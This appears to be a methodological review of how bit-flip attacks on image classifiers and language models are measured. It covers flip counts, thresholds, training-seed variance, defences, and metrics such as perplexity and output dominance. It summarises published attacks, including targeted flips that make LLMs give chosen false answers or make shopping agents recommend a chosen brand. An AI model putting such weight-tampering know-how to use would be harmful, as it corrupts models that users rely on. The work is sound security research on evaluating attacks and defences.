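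The share of vulnerable bits is misleading here too. In the compiled ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, 2.59% of the code bits were vulnerable in the floating-point version and 2.17% in the quantized one. But the quantized program had more than twice as much code, so the number of vulnerable bits rose from 8,091 to 15,846. The number fell by half for GoogLeNet and by 60% for DenseNet121. Chen and colleagues say that quantization did not make the attack surface significantly smaller. That fits ResNet50 but understates the drop in the other two networks, although each still had more than 10,000 vulnerable bits.

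These results matter to anyone who runs compiled networks, because a defence that protects only the weights would miss bit flips in the code. But an attack that needs 1.4 flips in code isn't necessarily nine times as efficient as one that needs 13 flips in weights. The two attacks change different things, so their counts belong in separate tables.

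## Comparing attacks across datasets, architectures and training runs

Flip counts from two attacks may not be comparable even when both attacks change the same kind of weight at the same bit-width, because the count also depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training. In 2019, the Bit-Flip Attack needed a median of 10 flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 on an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Nearly everything else about the two tests differed too, so these counts don't show that the ImageNet network is slightly harder to ruin.

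### The threshold on each dataset

Rakin and colleagues use accuracy thresholds of 11% on CIFAR-10, which is 1.1 times chance, and 0.2% on ImageNet, which is twice chance, so the ImageNet threshold looks more lenient.

The order reverses if the stricter threshold is the one that leaves a smaller share of the network's accuracy above chance. This share is 100% minus the chance-corrected drop. It is 1.2% for a ResNet-20 with a clean accuracy of 92% at the CIFAR-10 threshold, and 0.14% for a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 69.5% at the ImageNet threshold.

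A CIFAR-10 attack would have to stop at 20% accuracy to match the ImageNet threshold as a multiple of chance. An ImageNet attack would have to stop at about 0.95% to match the CIFAR-10 threshold as a share of the lead over chance. Either change could considerably affect the number of flips. The ResNet-20 networks of Hector and colleagues needed 8.5 flips on average to fall below 25% and 19.0 to fall below 11%, so a 20% threshold would give a count between the two.

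The GitHub user elliothe released the public code for the Bit-Flip Attack as *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, and an example from 2020 included with it shows how the flip count depends on the accuracy threshold. One flip in an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier, cut its ImageNet accuracy from 71.138% to 0.238%, effectively ruining it. The network still classified 119 of the 50,000 validation images correctly. The 2019 rule sets the threshold at 0.2%, which requires fewer than 100 correct images, so one flip was not enough. With a threshold of 0.95%, the count would be one.

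A fairer comparison across datasets would count the flips needed to remove a fixed share of each model's accuracy above chance. For a share of 90%, the accuracy thresholds would be 18.2% for the ResNet-20 and 7.0% for the ResNet-18. Both thresholds also avoid the range just above chance, where flip counts vary most.

### What else changes with the dataset

The threshold is only one of the differences between the two tests:

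| | CIFAR-10 test | ImageNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20, about 0.27 million weights | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| Number of classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attack set | 128 images | 256 images |
| Quantization | With retraining | Apparently without retraining |
| Threshold | 11% | 0.2% |
| Median number of flips | 10 | 13 |

The entry on ImageNet quantization is inferred from the public code, which quantizes pretrained networks directly. With this code, the 8-bit ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 69.498%, which matches the 69.50% that Rakin and colleagues reported.

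Using attack sets of equal size wouldn't make the tests equivalent, because ImageNet has far more classes than CIFAR-10. A set of 128 CIFAR-10 images includes about 13 from each class, while 256 ImageNet images can cover at most about a quarter of the classes.

*DeepNcode* comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it attacks 8-bit VGG-11 networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with images of the same size and thresholds of 1.1 and 1.2 times chance. The increase in flips from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 depended on the attack. On average, the Bit-Flip Attack needed about four times as many flips on CIFAR-100 (428.05 against 105.73), the N-to-1 version of T-BFA needed 2.6 times as many (214.96 against 81.75), and the ordinary 1-to-1 version needed 1.8 times as many.

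The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 versions of VGG-11 in *DeepNcode* probably differ in more than their training data. *DeepNcode* reports that decoding the protected weights at 4 bits took 2.9 times as long for the CIFAR-100 network as for the CIFAR-10 one. The 90 extra outputs can't account for that, so the CIFAR-100 network most likely has about three times as many weights. Some of the increase in flips may come from its size.

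To isolate the effect of the number of classes, a researcher could train one architecture on 10, 100 and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, changing only the output layer and keeping the image size, training settings, quantization method and search settings the same. More classes mean either more training images in total or fewer per class, so it would be sensible to try both.

### ResNet and VGG

Changing the architecture can matter more than changing the attack. Bai and colleagues needed an average of 7.37 flips for their single sample attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with ImageNet, but 69.89 on an 8-bit VGG-16. Their other results at 8 bits show how uneven the effect is:

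| Attack | ResNet-18, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet | Ratio | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample attack | 7.37 | 69.89 | 9.5 | 5.57 | 7.40 | 1.3 |
| Gradient descent attack | 18.54 | 197.05 | 10.6 | 26.83 | 21.54 | 0.8 |
| T-BFA, stealthy version | 24.57 | 363.78 | 14.8 | 9.91 | 14.53 | 1.5 |
| Fault sneaking attack | 441.21 | 1,030.03 | 2.3 | 185.51 | 253.92 | 1.4 |

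On ImageNet, every attack needed far more flips for VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, the differences were small, and the gradient descent attack needed fewer flips for VGG-16 than for ResNet-20.

Bai and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 is harder to attack partly because its layers are much wider, with more channels or neurons. They cite a similar claim by He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*. The single sample attack changes only the last layer, which has 4,096 inputs in the standard VGG-16 and 512 in ResNet-18.

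But their test of wider networks only weakly supports this explanation. Doubling the width of ResNet-18 raised the number of flips the single sample attack needed on ImageNet by only 15%. If each further doubling had the same effect, a network eight times as wide would need about 11 flips, far fewer than 70. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of ResNet-20 raised the number by 58%, to 8.79 flips, which is more than the ordinary VGG-16 needed. Width therefore had the larger effect on CIFAR-10, where the two architectures differed least.

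The search settings may also have contributed to the gap. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues started the single sample attack with a limit of 5 flips for ResNet-18 and 50 for VGG-16. They never tried a lower limit on VGG-16, so some attacks may have used more flips than they needed. This can't be the main reason for the gap, because the average of 69.89 flips is above 50, so many attacks must have failed at the starting limit. The gradient descent attack and T-BFA also show even larger gaps, although they have no such limit.

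For the single sample attack, a simple bound would help to test the explanation. Let G be the lead of the correct class's output over the target's, Δ the step size of the last layer and g_max the largest input to that layer in absolute value. One flip in an 8-bit weight moves the weight by at most 128 steps, so it can reduce the lead by at most 128Δ · g_max. The attack therefore needs at least

$$N_{\text{flip}} \ge \frac{G}{128\,\Delta\,g_{\max}}$$

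flips. Width doesn't appear in this formula. A wider layer can still raise the bound if each of its inputs is smaller, or if its largest weight is smaller and so makes Δ smaller. Calculating the bound for both networks on the same images would show how much of the gap comes from these quantities.

A direct test would be to train several versions of one architecture that differ only in the width of the last layer, from 512 to 4,096 inputs, and attack them with the same images, target classes and starting limit. If width is the main cause, the number of flips should rise towards VGG-16's. If the number stays near 8, the cause is something else, such as the two large fully connected layers before VGG-16's output layer.

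Architecture matters for untargeted attacks too. In elliothe's example, the first flip that broke MobileNet-V2 changed one weight from −41 to 87. On ResNet-18, the first flip changed a weight by the same amount, from 21 to −107, but lowered accuracy only from 69.498% to 67.538%. MobileNet-V2 may be more fragile because the changed weight belonged to a filter with only nine weights, so one wrong value dominated the filter's output.

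### One VGG-11 with two published averages

An attack can also need very different numbers of flips on two networks with the same architecture and dataset. Hector and colleagues noticed that He and colleagues had published two different results for what should have been the same VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The Bit-Flip Attack needed an average of 56.6 flips (standard deviation 35.2) in one experiment and 16.4 (standard deviation 1.14) in the other.

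The choice of attack set could hardly explain a 3.5-fold difference in the averages and a 31-fold difference in the standard deviations. When Hector and colleagues ran the original code, they got an average close to 56.

Someone had already raised the issue in the code's public repository, and He and colleagues responded by releasing a trained model that the attack ruins with only 10 flips. Hector and colleagues found that almost all of this model's weights are close to zero, except for one weight in each layer with an absolute value close to 3.

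Quantization makes a network with one outlier weight per layer unusually fragile, because flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by about the size of the largest weight in its layer. With an outlier of about 3, the flip changes even a near-zero weight by about 3. If the largest weight were 0.3, the change would be only about 0.3, so the outlier makes the effect of every top-bit flip in the layer about ten times as large.

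Hector and colleagues trained five VGG-11 networks of their own, found no such outliers, and consider the released model a special case. Its count of 10 is probably correct for that model but a poor guide to VGG-11 in general. It also doesn't fully explain the earlier figure of 16.4, which could have come from a similar model or from another difference between the experiments.

In the same paper, He and colleagues report that the attack needed 480.1 times as many flips on a defended VGG-11 as on an undefended one. If that ratio uses the baseline of 16.4 flips, using 56.6 instead would reduce it to about 139. The defence would still look strong, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which undefended VGG-11 is the baseline.

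### Learning rate and starting weights

Ordinary training settings can also change the number of flips. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hector and colleagues trained networks with initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, then ran the Bit-Flip Attack on them.

The largest effect was on a digit classifier made of four fully connected layers, where the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance differed by about 45 between the two learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.01, the search chose only bits in the last layer. At 0.1, 56% of the flips were in the second layer, 20% in the third and 24% in the last.

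VGG-11 was harder to attack when trained at the lower learning rate if the goal was an accuracy below 40%, and it took almost 20 more flips to reach the 20% threshold. But the learning rate may not be the only cause, because Hector and colleagues trained VGG-11 for 25 epochs at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, and the average clean accuracies were 85.4% and 87.9%. They trained ResNet-20 for the same number of epochs at both rates, and the learning rate made no visible difference to the attack, although clean accuracy changed by about three points.

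The method for choosing the starting weights mattered less. Hector and colleagues compared four common methods and found no significant difference for VGG-11 or ResNet-20. For the fully connected network, the largest difference was about 10 flips.

These results show that researchers can't attribute a difference of 20 or 40 flips to an attack or a defence if the training settings also changed. They come from small networks and two learning rates, so they don't provide a rule for training robust networks.

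### What a standard deviation covers

Even with identical settings, training starts from random weights, and the random seed that generates them affects the result. For each of Hector and colleagues' five ResNet-20 and five VGG-11 networks, the average number of flips to bring accuracy below 11%, with the standard deviation across five attack sets in brackets, was:

| Training run | ResNet-20 | VGG-11 |
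|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 (5.08) | 72.0 (36.01) |
| 2 | 18.8 (8.28) | 55.4 (20.92) |
| 3 | 21.4 (4.49) | 81.6 (25.5) |
| 4 | 27.4 (11.22) | 42.6 (9.02) |
| 5 | 7.0 (2.09) | 113.2 (51.92) |

The fifth ResNet-20 needed about 7 flips, give or take 2, while the other four needed between 18.8 and 27.4. A researcher who had trained only the fifth would have missed this variation. Clean accuracy would not have shown that the network was unusual, since ResNet-20 networks trained with these settings all scored between 87.9% and 88.6%.

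A standard deviation covers only what the researchers varied:

| Result | What varied between attacks | Trained networks per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack on CIFAR-10, 2019 | Attack set | 1 |
| Single sample attack | Attacked image and target class | 1 |
| Triggered samples attack | Target class | 1 |
| Hector and colleagues' 25 attacks | Attack set and training seed | 5 |

The single sample attack needs an average of 7.37 flips on ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 2.18 that combines differences between images with differences between target classes. Bai and colleagues could have separated the two by reporting an average for each target class. Their data can't show how much the count would change if someone retrained the ResNet-18.

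The effect of the training seed can be separated from that of the attack set in the same way. Let σ_T be the standard deviation between training runs and σ_A the standard deviation between attack sets on one network. If a researcher trains M networks and attacks each with K attack sets, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar N) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{MK}$$

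Estimating both from Hector and colleagues' results gives:

| Network and threshold | Average flips | σ_T | σ_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 11% | 19.0 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-20, 25% | 8.5 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| VGG-11, 11% | 73.0 | 22 | 36 |
| VGG-11, 25% | 15.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

These estimates are rough because there are only five networks of each kind. For ResNet-20, a threshold of 25% removes most of the variation between attack sets but leaves a large difference between training runs.

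Running more attacks on the same network reduces only the second term of the formula. If the aim is to estimate the average number of flips for ResNet-20 networks in general at the 11% threshold, five attacks on one network give a standard error of about 7.5 flips, and a hundred attacks on that network reduce it only to 6.6. One attack on each of five networks gives 4.6. Training extra networks takes more compute than running extra attacks, but the amount is modest for networks this small.

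### Defences and the difference between training runs

Many defences require retraining, so the defended and undefended networks differ in the randomness of their training as well as in the defence. Hector and colleagues warn that a defence's benefit may be no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

Piece-wise clustering, for example, made the Bit-Flip Attack need 2.09 times as many flips on an 8-bit ResNet-20, according to *DeepNcode*. Among Hector and colleagues' five undefended ResNet-20 networks, the highest average number of flips was 3.9 times the lowest. If a researcher picked two of these networks at random and called the second one "defended", there would be a one in five chance that it appeared to need more than 2.09 times as many flips as the first.

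Bai and colleagues did find that piece-wise clustering raised the number of flips for all four attacks in the architecture table above, on both datasets. But the four attacks target the same pair of networks on each dataset, so their results are not independent evidence about training. The size of the increase also varies greatly. For the stealthy version of T-BFA, Rakin and colleagues found that piece-wise clustering roughly doubled the number of flips, while Bai and colleagues found that it multiplied the number by 4.6 on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on ImageNet.

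Larger gains are less of a concern. He and colleagues report a best gain of 19.3 times for ResNet-20, much larger than the differences between undefended networks.

When a defence yields a smaller gain, researchers should train several networks with it and several without it, then check whether every defended network needs more flips than every undefended one. If the defence had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 20 comparisons with three networks of each kind, and once in 252 with five. The defended networks should also have clean accuracy similar to that of the undefended ones, or the comparison should include the accuracy they lost.

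### What a comparable result should state

There seems to be no shared benchmark from 2025 or 2026 that fixes these choices for attacks, though the search may have missed one. Recent papers share code. Zhang and colleagues published their verification tool with benchmarks, but these are for checking whether a network is provably safe, not for ranking attacks. Abumandour and colleagues shared a research artifact for their own study. *BARE-AI* (2026), which detects bit flips while a network is running, still uses random flips and progressive bit search as test attacks, on its own selection of networks and datasets.

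Using the same attack code doesn't make results comparable if the settings differ. In elliothe's examples, the attack set has 128 images for ResNet-18 but only 10 for MobileNet-V2, because a larger set exceeded the graphics card's memory.

Galil and colleagues give a partial example of how to compare results across datasets. They plot the relative loss of accuracy at different numbers of flips for popular image networks on datasets of textures, aircraft, food and cars. These plots don't depend on a threshold near chance accuracy, but they can't replace repeated training runs.

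Until a common benchmark exists, a paper should state at least:

- the architecture, number of weights, training settings and clean accuracy after quantization, with a link to the trained weights;
- how many networks the researchers trained for each setting, and the average flip count for each one;
- the largest weight in each layer compared with a typical one, which would reveal outliers like those in the released VGG-11;
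- the dataset, the number of classes and the accuracy threshold, both as a percentage and as a share of the lead over chance;
- the size and source of the attack set, and how many different sets the researchers tried;
- how they chose the target classes and attacked inputs;
- the flip limit, including its starting value, and the treatment of failed runs;
- what varied between the results behind each standard deviation.

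## Measuring bit-flip attacks on language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it, whereas an image classifier picks from a fixed list of classes. Researchers therefore replace classification accuracy with perplexity, multiple-choice scores or free-text scores, which can indicate very different amounts of damage from the same flip.

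### Perplexity, multiple choice and free text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. If the text has N tokens t_1, …, t_N, and the model gives each one the probability p(t_i) after reading the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, and an undamaged model with a few billion weights usually scores between 5 and 15 on Wikipedia text.

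Perplexity has no upper limit. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. A damaged model can do much worse by giving the correct token almost no probability. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026), which describes an attack meant to make models generate text endlessly, reports a perplexity of 5,288,426 for a DeepSeek model on one dataset.

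A ruined model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the scoring method. If the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D, the model still picks one of them and scores about 25%. If the model has to write the letter itself, it can write something other than A to D and score zero. Scores can also fall to near zero on free-text tests, such as maths problems.

Free text is also fragile because each token a model generates depends on the earlier ones, so one wrong token can corrupt all the text after it. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied random hardware errors in three language models and noted that an error can be catastrophic for one task and harmless for another.

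The same flip can therefore get very different scores. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, searched for single flips that ruin a model on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They then tested these flips on film-review sentiment (SST-2), school maths problems (GSM8K) and school science questions (ARC-Easy):

| Model | SST-2, before and after | GSM8K, before and after | ARC-Easy, before and after |
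|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 79%, 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95%, 0% | 62%, 0% | 83%, 41% |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy probably fell less because the usual scoring compares the probabilities of the listed answers. But 41% is well above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen3-8B kept some of its ability.

A small change in perplexity can also accompany a large change in a task score. *TFL* compares versions of its targeted attack on a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. After one version, the model had a WikiText score, presumably perplexity, of 7.49 and a maths accuracy of 65%. After another, the WikiText score was only 14% higher, at 8.52, but maths accuracy was 46%.

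### One bit at a time

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of these measures. The researchers, a different team from the developers of Aegis, used five methods to pick 64 candidate bits each in three language models. They flipped each bit alone, measured the effect and restored the weights before the next test. Two of the methods, DNL and 1-DNL, come from Galil and colleagues. The others are GDF, AttentionBreaker and progressive bit search.

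They measured perplexity on 128 records from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions. The table counts how many of the 64 bits raised perplexity to at least 1,000, followed by how many removed at least half of the model's MMLU accuracy:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1-DNL | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 12 |
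| GDF | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 61, 1 | 0, 0 | 48, 62 |
| Progressive bit search | 2, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 44 |

AttentionBreaker appears to severely damage Llama-2-7B when measured by perplexity, but does almost no harm by the accuracy criterion. Progressive bit search shows the opposite pattern on Mistral-7B, where at least seven of its bits removed half of the accuracy while perplexity stayed below 100.

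The Llama result is probably due to the use of relative accuracy drop as the metric, though this is an inference that Wang and colleagues don't state. A model that falls to chance loses less than half its accuracy if its clean score was less than twice chance. Llama-2-7B had a clean score of 47.1%, so a fall to chance, 25%, is a relative drop of only 0.47. To lose half its accuracy, it would have to score below 23.6%, which is worse than guessing. The same fall to chance is a drop of 0.54 for Gemma-2-2B, which had a clean score of 54.4%, and 0.61 for Mistral-7B, which had 64.1%.

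Flipping the bits AttentionBreaker selected may therefore have reduced Llama-2-7B to guessing in most of the 63 cases that fell short of the threshold. The published ranges can't confirm this because they only place the relative drop in those cases at 0.1 or more and below 0.5. Correcting the drop for chance accuracy would have avoided the problem.

Tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, support this explanation. Wang and colleagues flipped the same bit positions, without searching again, in nine such models, three built on each of the three language models. In the three based on Llama-2-7B, flipping each of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits removed at least half of the accuracy. These models had to write a word or phrase, so random guessing would score close to zero. But the weights and the tasks also differed, so the scoring may not be the only cause.

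The scoring of MMLU probably hid some of the damage too. For 60 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits on Llama-2-7B, the model's most probable first token was not A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions. If those answers had counted as wrong, accuracy would have been at most 10% and the relative drop at least 0.79. Only one bit caused a relative drop of 0.5 or more, so the scoring most likely compares only the four letters. It would therefore give roughly chance accuracy to a model that rarely answers with a letter.

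With a perplexity threshold of 100, two of the three vision-language models based on Gemma would count as broken before any flip, because their perplexities were already 178.24 and 102.91. The ratio of perplexity after the flip to perplexity before it would be easier to compare across models.

These counts also don't rank the five methods as complete attacks, because most of the methods select sets of bits to flip together. A bit that has little effect alone may have a much larger effect when flipped with others.

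### Output string dominance

A model that gives the same answer to every question is broken in a different way from one that gives varied wrong answers. Wang and colleagues measure this with output string dominance, the share of inputs that receive the most common output. If o_i is the output for input i after flipping bit b, then

$$D_b = \max_{s}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[o_i = s\right]$$

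A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the inputs got the same output. On MMLU, the output is the model's most probable first token.

For 18 of the bits that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B, dominance was above 0.5, meaning that the model gave the same answer to more than half of the questions. For 16 of these bits, that answer was "A". Yet at least 14 of the 18 lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of its clean value, so the model would seem nearly intact from its accuracy alone.

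This is possible because moderate dominance leaves plenty of room for correct answers. If the most common output is a letter that is correct for a share p_s of the questions, accuracy can't exceed

$$A' \le 1 - D_b + p_s$$

With p_s at 25% and dominance at 0.5, the limit is 75%, far above Llama-2-7B's clean score. At a dominance of 0.9, the limit falls to 35%.

Accuracy can also fall sharply without a dominant answer. For at least 31 of the bits that progressive bit search chose in Mistral-7B, the flip removed at least half of the accuracy while dominance stayed at or below 0.5.

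The content of the repeated output also matters. AttentionBreaker's bits often made models repeat a line break or blank text, which a user would notice at once, whereas a bias towards "A" could go unnoticed for a long time. Wang and colleagues don't report dominance for the unflipped models. On Llama-2-7B, it was probably at most 0.5, because none of DNL's 64 nearly harmless bits raised it above that. But crossing 0.5 would mean much less if dominance started at 0.45 than if it started at 0.3.

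### When one flip is enough

Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on MMLU and SST-2, which gives 14 cases for each choice of which parameters to attack. They counted a flip as critical if it alone pushed accuracy below chance, taken as 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2:

| Parameters open to attack | Cases in which one flip was enough | Critical flips found, MMLU | Critical flips found, SST-2 |
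|---|---|---|---|
| All, in bfloat16 | 14 of 14 | 8 to 53 | 7 to 62 |
| 8-bit weights only | 11 of 14 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 31 |
| 8-bit weights and the tensors kept at higher precision | 14 of 14 | 2 to 62 | 4 to 31 |

The three exceptions needed three, five and seven flips. In most of the other cases, one flip reduced accuracy to 0%.

That zero comes from exact matching, which gives credit only when the model's output equals the reference answer. Each figure is the best of three runs on 100 examples. Zero correct out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

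When a single flip is enough, the flip count is an exact minimum, but it cannot distinguish between successful attacks. In the tests on Mistral-7B, all five methods found at least one bit whose flip removed half of the accuracy, so they tie on minimum flip count. They differ widely in the share of candidates that worked, from 1 in 64 for DNL and GDF to 62 in 64 for AttentionBreaker.

The number of critical flips also matters because an attacker who can use any of several bits is more likely to find one in a flippable memory cell. In Abumandour and colleagues' simulations, the probability of finding one exact bit in such a cell was about 0.26% on the least vulnerable memory. For Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU, Guo and colleagues found 2 critical flips among the 8-bit weights and 53 in the bfloat16 version. Both attacks have a flip count of one, but if each bit has that probability independently, the chance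 of finding a usable one is about 0.5% for the 8-bit weights and 13% for the bfloat16 version.

The number of critical flips is a rough figure, because the search examines only its 100 highest-ranked candidates in each round and can miss others. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, one table in *SBFA* lists 4 critical flips and another lists 39 for what its caption describes as the same model and setting. The second table labels the row Llama3-8B-Instruct, so it may refer to an earlier version.

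Crashes also complicate measurement. In floating-point models, a flip can produce a number so large that the program stops with an error. Guo and colleagues avoid this by allowing only flips that keep a weight within the original range of its layer. When they ran a version of the Bit-Flip Attack without that limit on Qwen-1.8B, the run stopped with an error after four flips, yet their table lists the model's accuracy as 73%. A crashed model answers nothing, so 73% badly understates the damage. Papers should report crashes separately, since a crash might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a service.

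### Rare failures under random flips

Random bit flips usually do little harm to a quantized language model, but they can occasionally do extreme damage. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped each eligible bit of an 8-bit OPT-125M, a small language model, with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. They ran 500 trials with different random seeds. Perplexity rose from about 25 in the clean model to above 100 in 26 of the trials, and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

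The median does not reflect these failures, because 474 of the 500 trials had a perplexity of 100 or less. The mean is also misleading. If 499 trials had a perplexity of 25 and one had 6,442, the mean would be about 38, which would suggest moderate damage in a typical trial even though only one model had collapsed.

The share of trials above a stated threshold is more informative. Here it is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 7.5%. Liu and Chen chose a threshold of 100 because it lies above the clean perplexity of every model they tested. They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models, with the same flip probability:

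| Model | Average flips per trial | Trials above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models are about the same size and received almost the same number of flips, but one failed 34 times as often. With only 100 trials per model, Llama-2-7B would most likely have shown no failures. The highest perplexity, like the lowest flip count, depends on the number of trials.

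Liu and Chen traced some failures to single bit flips. One raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000, and another raised Llama-2-7B's from 5.18 to 21,800. In the cases they traced, the altered weight multiplied an unusually large internal signal, which magnified the error.

If every failure comes from a single critical bit, the failure rate gives a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. With n critical bits and a flip probability ρ, a trial fails with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)^n. Solving for n gives about 180 critical bits in OPT-125M, 115 in Qwen2.5-7B and three in Llama-2-7B.

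The last estimate seems to conflict with the results for AttentionBreaker, since all 64 of its bits raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to at least 100. With 64 critical bits, about 19 of the 1,000 random trials should have failed, but only one did. The number format probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues used one step size for a whole weight matrix, while Liu and Chen used a separate one for each output channel, which usually makes the jump from a flip smaller. Some of AttentionBreaker's bits may also lie outside the layers that Liu and Chen exposed to flips.

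The same pattern appears in floating-point models at much lower error rates. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports tests in which each bit of the bfloat16 weights and internal signals had a one in 100 million chance of flipping. Most runs stayed reasonably accurate, but in some, accuracy fell sharply towards zero.

Rare failures also make defences hard to evaluate. Liu and Chen's defence, which spreads large internal signals over many channels, had no failures in 1,000 trials on any of the four models. This is strong evidence that the defence reduces failures in Qwen2.5-7B, which had 34 without it, but almost no evidence that it does so in Llama-2-7B, which had only one. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, so Liu and Chen are right to warn that their result doesn't guarantee zero risk.

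### Targeted attacks on generated text

To measure a targeted attack on generated text, the evaluator has to decide which answers count as hits. In *TFL*, the attacker wants false answers to questions about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. An answer is a hit if it gives the attacker's keyword, such as "John Adams" or "Mount Chimborazo".

The main results list success only as true or false. The attack succeeded on all three models in both 8-bit and bfloat16 formats, with 3 to 14 flips. But two questions give little evidence of how often it would work on other questions. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of two would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. A simple keyword search could also count an answer such as "George Washington, not John Adams" as a success.

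The choice of false answer strongly affects the flip count. On Qwen3-8B, making the model name William Henry Harrison, a later president, took 1 flip, while making it say "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name, took 8. For both questions together, plausible false answers took 4 flips and unrelated ones took 32.

The loss before the attack helps to explain the gap. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of the keyword's tokens, so it can be converted to a typical probability per token. The loss of 7.50 for "William Henry Harrison" corresponds to about 1 in 1,800, and the loss of 15.39 for "Sakiko" corresponds to about 1 in 4.8 million. Attacks with different target answers are therefore not directly comparable. The same problem affects comparisons between models when the researcher picks a different plausible answer for each one, as *TFL*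 does for the president question.

The attack should preserve the model's reading comprehension (measured on DROP), maths ability (GSM8K) and factual knowledge (TriviaQA). The DROP score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. After the attack, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 76% on DROP, 81% on GSM8K and 48% on TriviaQA.

Those numbers are hard to judge because the main table has no row for the unattacked models. Another attack in the table, with a different aim, left TriviaQA accuracy 19 to 25 points higher than TFL did on the three 8-bit models. If the test conditions were the same, the models lost a good deal of factual knowledge under TFL, which doesn't fit the claim of "almost no or minor degradation".

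Clean scores from another paper can't replace missing ones. *SBFA*, by the same three researchers as *TFL*, reports a GSM8K score of 62% for the unattacked bfloat16 Qwen3-8B, while *TFL* reports 85% for the attacked model. The attack is unlikely to have improved the model's maths, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. A paper should use exactly the same test before and after the attack.

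Other studies use more test cases. In *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked shopping assistants so that a word in the user's request would make them recommend a chosen brand. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their attack had a success rate of 97.3% and a score of 90.0% on clean inputs. Flip-S, a competing attack, had a success rate of 81.5% but a clean score of only 20.0%. Most of the clean scores in their table are multiples of five points, which suggests that each was computed from a small number of tasks.

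*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) measures attack success on 78 samples separate from its validation set and uses perplexity on clean text to check for side effects. With 78 samples, 70 successful attacks would give a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 95% for the success rate. Perplexity is convenient but could miss a loss of specific skills, such as the fall in maths accuracy in the DeepSeek example.

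For some attacks, neither accuracy nor a target answer shows whether the attack worked. The attack in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* is meant to make a model write far more text than it should, so the relevant measure is the length of the output before and after the flips. One version of the attack left Mixtral's accuracy at sorting news articles almost unchanged, at 83.8% before the flips and 84.0% after.
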